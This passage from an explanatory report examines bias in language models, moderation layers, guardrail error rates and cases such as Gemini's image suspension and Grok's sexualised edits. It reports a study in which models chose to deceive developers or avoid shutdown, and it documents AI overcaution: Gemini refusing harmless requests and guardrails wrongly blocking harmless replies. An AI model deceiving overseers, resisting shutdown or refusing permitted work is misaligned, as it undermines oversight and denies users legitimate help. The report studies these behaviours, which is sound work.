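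Experiments support some of this. Longpre and colleagues showed that reducing the amount of toxic text in training data makes models worse at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in their models' internal activity. A simple classifier using that activity could separate toxic from harmless text slightly better if the model had been trained on 4chan data. Their DPO results also show directly that such exposure can make toxicity easier to train away, at least in small models and with one source of abuse.

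A model trained on 4chan text recognises abuse better and also responds better to preference training, but the link between the two findings is conjecture, because none of these experiments changed recognition alone to see whether avoidance followed. The contrast between knowledge and propensities is also speculative, as O'Brien and colleagues say, because it rests on comparing separate studies with different models, filters and tests. A proper test would remove both kinds of text from the same collection and give the resulting models the same later training.

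*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), however, found a propensity that filtering did reduce. Models of 6.9 billion parameters had to choose between two actions in situations where an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data, including stories about evil machines, reduced this to 31%. The test used multiple-choice questions about the conduct of AI systems, so toxicity may respond differently.

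Tice and colleagues got a much larger effect without removing anything. They added invented documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, and the rate of bad choices fell to 9%. The improvement in Maini and colleagues' experiment also came from what they added. A provider mainly worried about abusive behaviour therefore has better reason to add good examples than to delete every bad one.

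Neither approach does much to reduce subtle bias unless the provider targets it. A toxicity filter keeps sentences in which the nurse is "she" and the engineer is "he", because they aren't toxic.

### The biases of raters and developers

Every tool described so far depends on somebody's judgement of what is acceptable. Perspective was trained on forum comments that people had marked as insulting or threatening, and Longpre and colleagues note that it reflects those people's values and wrongly flags some neutral text. For Beam, a language model labelled web pages using a handwritten prompt that described a high-quality page. A classifier trained on those labels removed 55% of the English text that had passed the earlier filters. Non-English web pages made up 5% of the finished model's training data.

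Preference training adds the raters' tastes to the model. Five people labelled each pair of replies for Beam, and Reflection AI averaged the scores of the three who agreed most. This guards against careless raters, but it discards the scores of a consistent minority. If three raters score a reply 5, 5 and 4 for tone and two find it insulting and score it 1, the label is 4.7, while the mean of all five scores is 3.2. If those two belong to the group the reply describes, the label leaves out the most important information.

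The questions raters answer matter as much as who the raters are. None of the nine attributes for Beam covers whether a reply treats men and women alike or gives both sides of a political dispute. Raters would struggle to judge the first anyway, because they see one pair of replies at a time and unequal treatment shows up only across many pairs.

Optimisation can then magnify a small preference. Suppose a model writes for and against rent control equally often, and raters prefer the reply in favour 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the formula for the ideal end point, the trained model's odds of arguing in favour are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta=1$, it argues in favour 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the odds are about 58 to 1 and it argues in favour 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the ideal but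 moves the model in the same direction, so a mild majority among a few hundred raters can become nearly the only answer that millions of users receive.

### Google suspends Gemini's images of people

A developer's attempt to correct bias can itself cause faulty outputs. In February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Within weeks, users were posting its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms and of American founding fathers who were not white. On 22 February, Google suspended the generation of images of people.

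Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained the failure in a company blog post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google brought back images of people that August, with a newer image model and at first only for paying users.

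Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the image model's weights or only the instructions sent with each request, so the case doesn't prove what training does, but it does show how a correction overshoots. Google had a real skew to fix, because image generators trained on web pictures tend to repeat the stereotypes in those pictures. But it pushed for variety about as strongly for "a German soldier in 1943" as for "a football player". In the earlier notation, the right size of $\lambda$ depends on the request $x$, and it is close to zero for the soldier.

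### One standard for every user

The main reason to correct the model itself is that one change improves the answers every user gets, including the customers of small firms that could never test for bias themselves. When a provider publishes the weights, as Reflection AI does, training is also the provider's last chance to address biased or harmful outputs.

One drawback of changing the model during training is that the provider sets its standard before it knows who will use the model or for what. For example, a model that avoids all racist language is no use for finding racial covenants in old deeds. Mistakes also reach every user, just as improvements do.

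One reply is that the request contains much of the context. Gemini's users had typed "1943" and "German soldier", and a better-trained system would have taken those words into account. More capable models seem to make fewer errors of this kind. When Reflection AI enlarged the model it used for safety training from 100 to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method, refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the model became 3.1% worse at handling harmful ones.

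Other context never appears in what the user types. The Austrian employment service knew that its users were looking for work and that its own specification required gender equality. A deployer can put such facts in the system prompt, but they help only if the provider has trained the model to act on them. Beam's hierarchy of principles is an attempt at this, with defaults that a deployer can change and a safety tier that it cannot. The difficulty is then deciding what belongs in the safety tier. If the company's safety policy treated quoting a racist clause as unsafe, the county searching its deeds could not override it.

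Defenders of upstream correction can also point out that leaving a model alone is not neutral. An uncorrected model also applies the same standards to every user, those of whoever wrote the web pages it learned from. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show which correction to make. No context could make sexual images of children acceptable, so a fixed rule in the model sacrifices no useful flexibility. But in careers advice or politics, the right answer depends on the country and the person asking, so a provider does better to train the model to use the context it is given than to settle the answer in advance.

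## Whether a fix to the model carries over to products built on it

A provider that corrects a model usually hopes to improve every product that uses it. How far it succeeds depends on bias transfer, in which a model's biases carry over into the products and tasks developers adapt it for. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model pass into the tasks developers fine-tune it for and cause harm there. The paper also describes a weaker version, in which the pretrained model mostly determines the harm downstream.

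If bias transfers from a model to the products built on it, one correction to the model could improve thousands of products. Until someone makes that correction, deployers inherit biases from training data they have never seen. Correcting the model achieves little outside the provider's own products if bias does not transfer, and each deployer then has to find and fix its own problems.

Some researchers test whether a model's biases carry over by comparing them before and after adaptation. Others change the model's biases and check whether the adapted version changes too, which a provider needs to know before paying for a correction.

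### Early tests on fine-tuned classifiers

The first experiments used models such as RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words and do not write replies. Developers fine-tuned them into classifiers, for example to flag hate speech.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues found in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) that a bias correction could persist after fine-tuning. Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because the names of some groups often appear in abuse. The researchers trained RoBERTa on half of a set of posts from the social network Gab, with a penalty whenever a group's name influenced the prediction. They then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the model on the other half without the penalty.

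One experiment measured how unevenly false alarms fell on different groups, with 0 as the ideal. An uncorrected classifier scored 21.5, and one built on a model corrected upstream with a training penalty scored 10.0. Extra training without the penalty lowered the score only to 17.7, so most of the improvement came from the correction. Applying the penalty directly in the downstream training lowered the score further, to 4.8.

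The benefit of correcting a model's bias usually carried over when the model was then trained on posts from a different forum, but not always when it was trained on a different task. One model was corrected for gender bias while learning to predict occupations, and then learned to work out whom a pronoun refers to. It ended up slightly more biased than a model that had skipped the first stage. Correcting several biases in one model also gave unstable results.

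Steed and colleagues were more pessimistic. They removed the main direction associated with bias from RoBERTa's numerical representations of words, then fine-tuned the model to predict people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies stripped of pronouns. The correction reduced bias in the model but hardly affected the fine-tuned classifier. However strong the correction, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". A classifier trained from random weights, with no pretraining, showed much the same disparities.

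The fine-tuning data explained more of the classifier's gender gap than the underlying model's bias did. When the share of biographies using "she" in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the underlying model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative success rate.

Yet balancing the pronouns in the fine-tuning data barely reduced bias in a pretrained model. In a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, the classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Deleting every comment in the fine-tuning data that mentioned an identity group left the pattern of bias nearly unchanged (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), but removed it in a model without pretraining. Some of the bias must therefore have come from pretraining, even though the attempt to remove it upstream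 had failed.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar tests on BERT, a model of about 110 million parameters. They also found that balancing the pronouns did not help. But when they deleted the 75 words the model most closely associated with "he" and "she" from the biographies, bias fell in every occupation. The pronoun counts did not include gendered words such as "mother".

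The early results conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole network on a related task, while Steed and colleagues edited its word representations, which fine-tuning could then overwrite. Researchers also measured bias in incompatible ways. According to *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, the most common measure of fairness in upstream models does not predict fairness in the models built on them. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that a deployer adapts by writing instructions.

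### The same pattern after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested text-generating models trained to follow instructions: Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. Their main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, the grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The mechanic thanked the receptionist and handed her the keys." The other half are ambiguous, as in "The mechanic called the receptionist because she was late."

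For each occupation $o$, they calculated a selection bias, the difference between how often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male and when it was female:

$$b_o=P(\text{model chooses }o\mid\text{male pronoun})-P(\text{model chooses }o\mid\text{female pronoun})$$

A positive value means the model associates the occupation with men. The size of the bias is the average of $|b_o|$ over all 40 occupations, with absolute values taken so that positive scores for occupations like mechanic don't cancel negative scores for occupations like receptionist. Sivakumar and colleagues measured $b_o$ first by having the model continue a sentence, and then by giving it a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. They used the same measure both times, which avoided a weakness of the earlier work.

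In every model, the two sets of values had a correlation of at least 0.94. This means the pattern persisted, but correlation does not measure the size of the bias. If a prompt halved every $b_o$, so that values of 40, 10 and −30 became 20, 5 and −15, the correlation would be exactly 1. Llama 3 70B came close to this. When it answered questions, its average bias fell by more than half, from 22.0% to 9.9%, but the occupations kept almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.94.

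The smaller Llama's bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3% on sentences where grammar determined the answer, but rose slightly on ambiguous ones, from 46.0% to 48.7%. Users' questions are often ambiguous, so a test with clear right answers can make a product look fairer than it is.

The prompts did not change the weights, so it is unsurprising that the biases kept their pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause, and they did not test prompts on a corrected model. Many deployers adapt models without changing the weights. The Austrian employment service, for example, used prompts and retrieved documents. Such a deployer should expect the model's stereotypes to remain unless something in the prompt or the documents counteracts them.

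The evidence for other kinds of bias is more limited. Sivakumar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on BBQ-lite, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and found correlations of at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The age result compares only two groups, old and not old, so the correlation tends to be close to 1 whenever the groups keep the same order.

### Prompts that try to remove the bias

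Telling a model to be fair has a small effect on its bias. In an earlier version of *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B's average bias was 25.8% when they asked it to promote gender equality and 32.8% when they asked it to embrace misogyny. Across all four models, the correlations between pre-trained bias and bias when prompted stayed at 0.92 or higher whatever the instruction.

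The later study tried more elaborate methods. One had the model answer and then reconsider its answer to remove bias. A second, "causality-based" method asked the question with neutral placeholders, then again with the original words. A third stated the opposite of the stereotype, for example that most people in a mainly female occupation are men. The table gives the average bias on WinoBias, with the correlation in brackets.

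| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8% (0.98) | 9.9% (0.94) | 28.2% (0.97) |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% (0.96) | 11.8% (0.94) | 29.7% (0.98) |
| Reconsider the answer | 29.6% (0.97) | 10.6% (0.95) | 29.6% (0.97) |
| Neutral placeholders | 5.7% (0.69) | 6.0% (0.88) | 18.0% (0.93) |
| Opposite stereotype, "most" | 9.3% (−0.47) | 18.1% (−0.74) | 12.3% (0.58) |
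| Opposite stereotype, "all" | 18.1% (−0.62) | 29.0% (−0.80) | 15.5% (0.87) |

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt-based remedy works consistently. This is clearest for the opposite stereotypes, where a negative correlation means the model has started to favour men for mainly female jobs and women for mainly male ones. In Llama 3 70B, which initially had little bias, this overshoot nearly tripled the average bias.

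That conclusion understates how well the placeholders did, because it rests largely on correlation. They reduced the size of the bias in all three models. But with them, Falcon's accuracy on unambiguous sentences fell from 92.8% to 77.1%, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ-lite questions about physical appearance fell from 76.5% to 59.4%. A deployer could reasonably use placeholders if it tested them on its own model and task.

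Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning may respond better to such prompts. Their own results are mixed, since placeholders disrupted the pattern more in the smaller Llama than in the larger one, which scores much higher on a test of understanding and reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that models show less implicit bias when they reason before answering. Implicit bias here means associations that appear in indirect tests even when a model avoids open prejudice. The reduction was selective, so a deployer cannot rely on reasoning to remove every bias.

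### Correcting newer models before adapting them

If deployers can't reliably prompt a bias away, the stage of training at which the model acquires it matters. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined over 780 saved copies of open models from different points in training. They gave each copy pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and recorded how often it gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

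In OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest during the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. The preference then stayed roughly level, and post-training changed it only slightly. Yahia and colleagues conclude that bias can be corrected effectively only during pretraining.

This seems to contradict Gadhia and colleagues, who found that post-training roughly tripled the odds that a character in OLMo 3's stories was a woman. But post-training can change the proportion of women across all jobs while leaving the stereotypes about particular jobs in place, as it did in those stories. The two studies also used different versions of the model and different tests.

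Intervening earlier, in the training data, is also difficult. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 mixtures of data. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both of their tests, but raised racial bias on one test and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the top-rated documents increased bias in one collection by 3.7 percentage points and reduced it in another by 1.9. The researchers did not test whether correcting a model also corrects a product built on it, so their evidence does not fully support their recommendation.

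*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It reports that a correction to a base model's weights also worked when added to that model's instruction-tuned version. The paper predicts that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased, but the correction was added after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that it would survive fine-tuning.

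Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did make the correction first. They worked with Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3, and used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Training reduced the gap between the two probabilities

$$|p(\text{women}\mid x)-p(\text{men}\mid x)|$$

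while a penalty kept the model's behaviour on neutral text close to the original. They then used the corrected models to make predictions about credit, employment and income, in some cases after further fine-tuning. They chose the final version of each system for its accuracy, not its fairness, so they did not favour their own method by selecting the fairest results.

Differences between men and women fell in most settings, with little loss of accuracy. Fixes applied to the task itself, such as adding training examples with the genders swapped, reduced them further. This is the best evidence here that an upstream fix can carry over to a product that makes decisions. It covers only binary gender and predictions from structured records, so it does not show that the same fix would improve a chatbot's careers advice.

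Testing whether a fix carries over means correcting a model and comparing the products built on it before and after. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from small or older open models. Outsiders cannot run the same test on a leading company's closed model.

### A fairness constraint that a deployer can undo

A provider's correction can also affect deployers who do not want it, or who want a different one. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Supply Chains*, using more than 10,000 small image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds usually appeared against water, so a classifier could learn to rely on the background. The researchers treated the background like a person's sex or race, as something that should not affect the decision.

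In one experiment, researchers trained an upstream model to minimise $E+\alpha_pU$, where $E$ is its prediction error, $U$ measures unfair differences between backgrounds, and $\alpha_p$ sets how much fairness counts. A simulated deployer then retrained only the final layer to minimise $E+\alpha_vU$, using its own weight $\alpha_v$ and sometimes a different definition of fairness. Both weights ranged from 0 to 25.6.

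The deployer could undo the upstream constraint, so starting from a fair model did not guarantee a fair product. But the constraint still had a cost. Let $A(g;\alpha_p)$ be the highest accuracy that any downstream model achieved with a fairness gap of at most $g$. As a general trend,

$$\alpha_p'>\alpha_p\quad\Rightarrow\quad A(g;\alpha_p')\le A(g;\alpha_p)$$

The more strictly the provider enforced fairness, the more accuracy a deployer had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. Deployers gained no consistent benefit from using the provider's definition of fairness.

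A likely reason is that the final layer can only combine features that earlier layers compute. Training a network to ignore the background may weaken features that also help to identify the bird, and a deployer who retrains only the final layer cannot rebuild them.

Hopkins and colleagues also derived a mathematical version of the result. They describe the deployer's model as a weighted sum of the upstream model's features and write $\lVert r\rVert$ for the overall size of the weights. Under their assumptions,

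$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}\,C_5\;\le\;\lVert r\rVert\;\le\;\eta_v\,C_6$$

Here $\varepsilon_p$ measures how much the upstream model's output still depends on the trait the provider wanted it to ignore, and $\varepsilon_v$ measures the same dependence downstream. The deployer wants its own model to ignore another trait, and $\eta_v$ measures how far it falls short. Undoing the provider's constraint increases $\varepsilon_v$, which raises the minimum size of the weights and can force $\eta_v$ up. $C_5$ and $C_6$ depend on the features and weights, so the inequality doesn't set a fixed trade-off between the provider's fairness goal and the deployer's.

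Hopkins and colleagues point out that having no fairness constraint is also a design choice with downstream effects, so this is not an argument for leaving models uncorrected. Their experimental setup is also very different from a modern language model. A firm that fine-tunes more than the final layer might recover lost features, or remove the provider's correction more completely.

### Explanations that get worse along the chain

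When a product treats people unequally, its deployer needs to know which component caused it. Hopkins and colleagues' other main result is about how reliably firms can pass that information along. In their example of a hiring tool, one company's software reads a scanned CV, another's extracts the text, a third's predicts how good the candidate is, and the employer's own system makes the recommendation.

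An explanation in this setting states how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Each firm estimates this for its own component and passes the estimate on, and the last firm combines them by multiplication, using the chain rule from calculus. Small errors in the estimates then combine too. For a chain of $d$ components, with the furthest upstream numbered $d$ and the final product numbered 1, Hopkins and colleagues prove that

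$$e_1\le C_3^{\,d-1}e_d+C_4\sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1}C_3^{\,\tau-1}$$

where $e_d$ is the expected squared error in the first supplier's explanation and $e_1$ is the error in the final one. If $C_3=2$ and both $C_4$ and $e_d$ equal 1, the limit on the error is 3 for a chain of two components and 31 for a chain of five. If $C_3$ is below 1, the limit levels off, so long chains do not always produce exponential growth.

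In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, explanations assembled from suppliers' reports differed more from the correct ones as the chain grew longer and as each component drew on more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed these explanations to overturn the decision would also have had to change more about their application than one who had an explanation of the whole system.

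The theorem assumes numerical inputs, outputs that change smoothly and independent errors, so it does not apply directly to a chatbot that exchanges text with a search engine. For systems that meet these assumptions, a deployer can avoid the accumulated error by testing the whole chain itself. That can take hundreds or thousands of queries for each explanation, and every supplier has to allow them.

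## Moderating outputs once a system is in use

A deployer that cannot retrain its model can still control which replies reach its users. Moderation takes place at several points between a user's request and the reply they see, and different organisations control these points. For example, a furniture shop might run a customer chatbot on a model it rents from a provider, and a customer might ask the chatbot for a message that will scare an ex-partner into repaying a loan.

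### From the request to the reader

Two usage policies apply before the customer types anything. The provider's policy covers what the shop may build, and the shop's terms cover what customers may do with the chatbot. Each policy gives the company that wrote it grounds to suspend an account or end a contract, but neither can stop a reply.

The shop also writes the system prompt, which might limit the chatbot to furniture and deliveries. A narrow prompt prevents many harmful replies that the shop did not anticipate, but the model does not always follow it.

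A guardrail then checks the input by reading the request and returning a label or a score. The shop can run its own guardrail, and the provider can run another on its servers. This request is hard to classify because the customer may want to threaten violence or only to mention small-claims court.

If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. The provider controls this layer, because the model learns during training when to refuse. Unlike a classifier, the model can also write a firm letter that mentions legal action but contains no threat.

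An output check then examines the finished reply. Either company can run one. Its advantage over the input check is that it uses what the model actually wrote instead of a prediction based on the request.

After the chatbot delivers a reply, moderation depends on people. Customers can report bad replies to the shop, but this customer asked for the threat and has no reason to complain. The ex-partner has a reason but may not know that a chatbot wrote the message. Reviewers at the shop or the provider read reports and samples of conversations, and they can tighten a filter or close an account. If the customer posts the message on a social network, the network's moderators decide whether it stays up, usually without seeing the conversation that produced it.

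Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that firms like the shop add prompt guidelines and "safe-mode" settings to a model that someone else controls. Any single check before delivery can block an output, so the shop can add restrictions to the provider's but cannot lift a block that the provider applies on its own servers.

### The boundaries in OpenAI's Model Spec

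OpenAI's Model Spec shows how a provider can divide this control. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, the firms that build products on the models, direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within whatever the developer allows. The version published on 29 October 2026 is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

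The Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only the Spec itself can set rules at the highest level, called root, and that this hierarchy is essentially unchanged from the previous version. OpenAI had explained in March that hard rules, such as the one against helping someone build a bomb, hold whatever a developer or user asks, while defaults apply until someone changes them. For example, the chatbot avoids abuse by default but should generally mock a user who asks it to.

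The model can adapt its default tone to a user without being told to, but it should depart from its default of objectivity only on an explicit instruction. A user can ask for the case against rent control, and a campaign group can build a chatbot that always argues that case. But under the October version, the model should not take a political side based on a guess about what the user wants to hear.

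The same principle applies to information from earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reported that preferences a model infers from context must never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If a careers service's system prompt forbids its chatbot to consider a user's sex, the chatbot should follow that prompt even if past conversations suggest that the user expects to be offered traditionally female jobs.

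In another example from the Spec, a user who once mentioned that she was pregnant later asks for help with a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. A guardrail that checks only the draft could not catch this mistake, since a sentence about a pregnancy is neither abusive nor illegal. The model can recognise the problem because it has the earlier conversation, which is a reason to rely partly on its judgement even in a product with good filters.

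The Spec covers the model's behaviour but not product features, monitoring or enforcement of the usage policies. OpenAI already acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, that model behaviour alone could not deal with every risk. The company also accepts that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes, so a deployer has to test whether the model follows its instructions. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

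### Why most blocks can be wrong

A guardrail can do very well in tests and still be wrong most of the time it blocks a reply. Suppose a service generates 10 million replies a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. If its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block 9,500 harmful replies and 99,900 harmless ones each day.

The guardrail blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful replies and misses 500. It also blocks 1% of the 9,990,000 harmless replies, which is 99,900. Fewer than 9% of the 109,400 blocked replies are therefore harmful.

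The cause is the rarity of harmful replies. If $\pi$ is the share of replies that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful replies the guardrail catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies it wrongly blocks, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct}=\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}$$

With $\pi$ at 1 in 1,000, $c$ must be 999 times as large as $f$ for half the blocks to be correct, but here it is only 95 times as large. If the same guardrail were used on a careers chatbot where 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful, only about 1 block in 1,000 would be correct. A deployer therefore learns little from a published accuracy figure until it knows how common harmful replies are in its own product.

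Most guardrails can produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a reply. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful replies but also more harmless ones. The size of each increase depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless replies follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the original error rates.

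| Threshold | Harmful replies stopped | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6,000 | 4,000 | 999 | 86% |
| High | 8,100 | 1,900 | 9,990 | 45% |
| Original | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 499,500 | 1.9% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the filter blocks more harmless replies for each extra harmful one it stops. Moving from the very high threshold to the high one blocks about 4 extra harmless replies for each extra harmful one. The next step blocks about 64, and the move to the low threshold blocks 999. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. Few people would object to losing 999 harmless pictures to prevent one image of child sexual abuse, but losing that many harmless replies to prevent one rude remark would be absurd. An operator can set a separate threshold for each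 kind of content, but to do so it has to decide how bad each kind is.

Human review cannot correct all the errors at this volume. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each blocked reply and works eight hours a day, the service needs about 114 reviewers every day to keep up, and they would never see the 500 harmful replies that got through.

A second automated check is cheaper. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If either check can block a reply, the number of harmful replies missed falls from 500 to 25, but the number of harmless replies blocked nearly doubles to 198,801. If both must agree before the system blocks a reply, wrongly blocked replies fall to 999 and about 90% of blocks are correct, but missed harmful replies rise to 975. Requiring agreement seems worthwhile unless both checks tend to make the same mistakes, which researchers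 can test.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared four data filters with three guardrails to find out whether the systems agree with one another, which groups' mentions they remove, and whether people would make the same decisions.

The researchers split 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into sentences. They took the 72,659 sentences flagged by at least one data filter and another 257,210 that no filter had flagged. They then used name recognition and the database Wikidata to identify which sentences mentioned people of a particular gender or region of origin.

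Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual terms (Shutterstock). The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, were classifiers for toxic or abusive text. The guardrails were Llama-Guard-3 from Meta, MD-Judge from an academic project, and Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba. All three had about eight billion parameters, so size could not explain differences between them.

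Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two systems would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each flagged sentences at random at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.604, while Llama-Guard had only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard.

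The developers defined harm differently, which probably explains part of the gap. On the sentences that no data filter had flagged, over two-thirds of Llama-Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's verdicts concerned representation and toxicity. Qwen3Guard put 22.8% of its verdicts under "politically sensitive" topics. A deployer that uses one of these guardrails with its default settings also adopts the guardrail developer's list of harms.

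Two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, behaved rather like the list of sexual words, with kappas of 0.498 and 0.504 against it. Llama-Guard's kappa with the list was 0.249. The other three data filters agreed only weakly with every guardrail. Some overlap is expected between systems that look for sexual content, so the figures do not prove that the guardrails ignore context.

The differences between groups were large. The table shows how often the sexual word list and each guardrail flagged sentences that mentioned a group.

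| Sentences mentioning | Sexual word list | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

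These rates come only from the 72,659 sentences that a data filter had already flagged, so they do not mean that a guardrail blocks 38% of all sentences about transgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the rates also include sentences it labelled "controversial", a category between safe and unsafe.

The result for Central Americans is also harder to interpret because almost all the sentences about them in the starting sample contained a term from the sexual word list. The guardrails may have reacted to sexual content rather than to the origin of the people mentioned. A test that changed only the group named in each sentence would separate the two explanations. Either way, a guardrail that blocks such sentences removes much of what this sample contains about Central Americans.

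Stranisci and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. The slur list flagged 3.5% of sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people, and Dolma flagged only 8.1% of sentences about Central Americans. MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men. The evidence is strongest that the sexual word list and the three guardrails flag mentions of women and transgender people too often.

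Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the data filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. Dolma, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. They also wanted to keep political opinions. All three guardrails flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of admitting foreigners to gain voters, and one student objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. A guardrail that blocks such sentences from one side more than the other could slant a chatbot's political answers.

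The 91.3% is not an estimate of how often guardrails are wrong in use, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be the doubtful ones. Its match with the share of wrong blocks in the worked example above is a coincidence. Two annotators also cannot represent the range of public opinion. They agreed on 85% of decisions, but because both kept most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, and their kappa was only 0.46.

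The students were also deciding whether to remove the document from training data. Someone might keep an escort advertisement in a training collection and still not want a shop's chatbot to write one. The guardrails classified isolated web sentences instead of replies in a conversation. The audit is good evidence that guardrails disagree and that their errors can fall unevenly on different groups, but it does not show how many of a deployer's own blocks are wrong. It also weakens the case for requiring two guardrails to agree, because all three flagged women and transgender people more often, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

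### Grok edits photographs of real people

The guardrails in the audit seem to remove too much. The image-editing feature of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let too much through. xAI also owns the social network X, where users can ask Grok's account for pictures and the account posts the results publicly.

The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests multiplied for Grok to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

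In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 41% of the new images, or 1.8 million (about 200,000 a day), were sexualised images of women.

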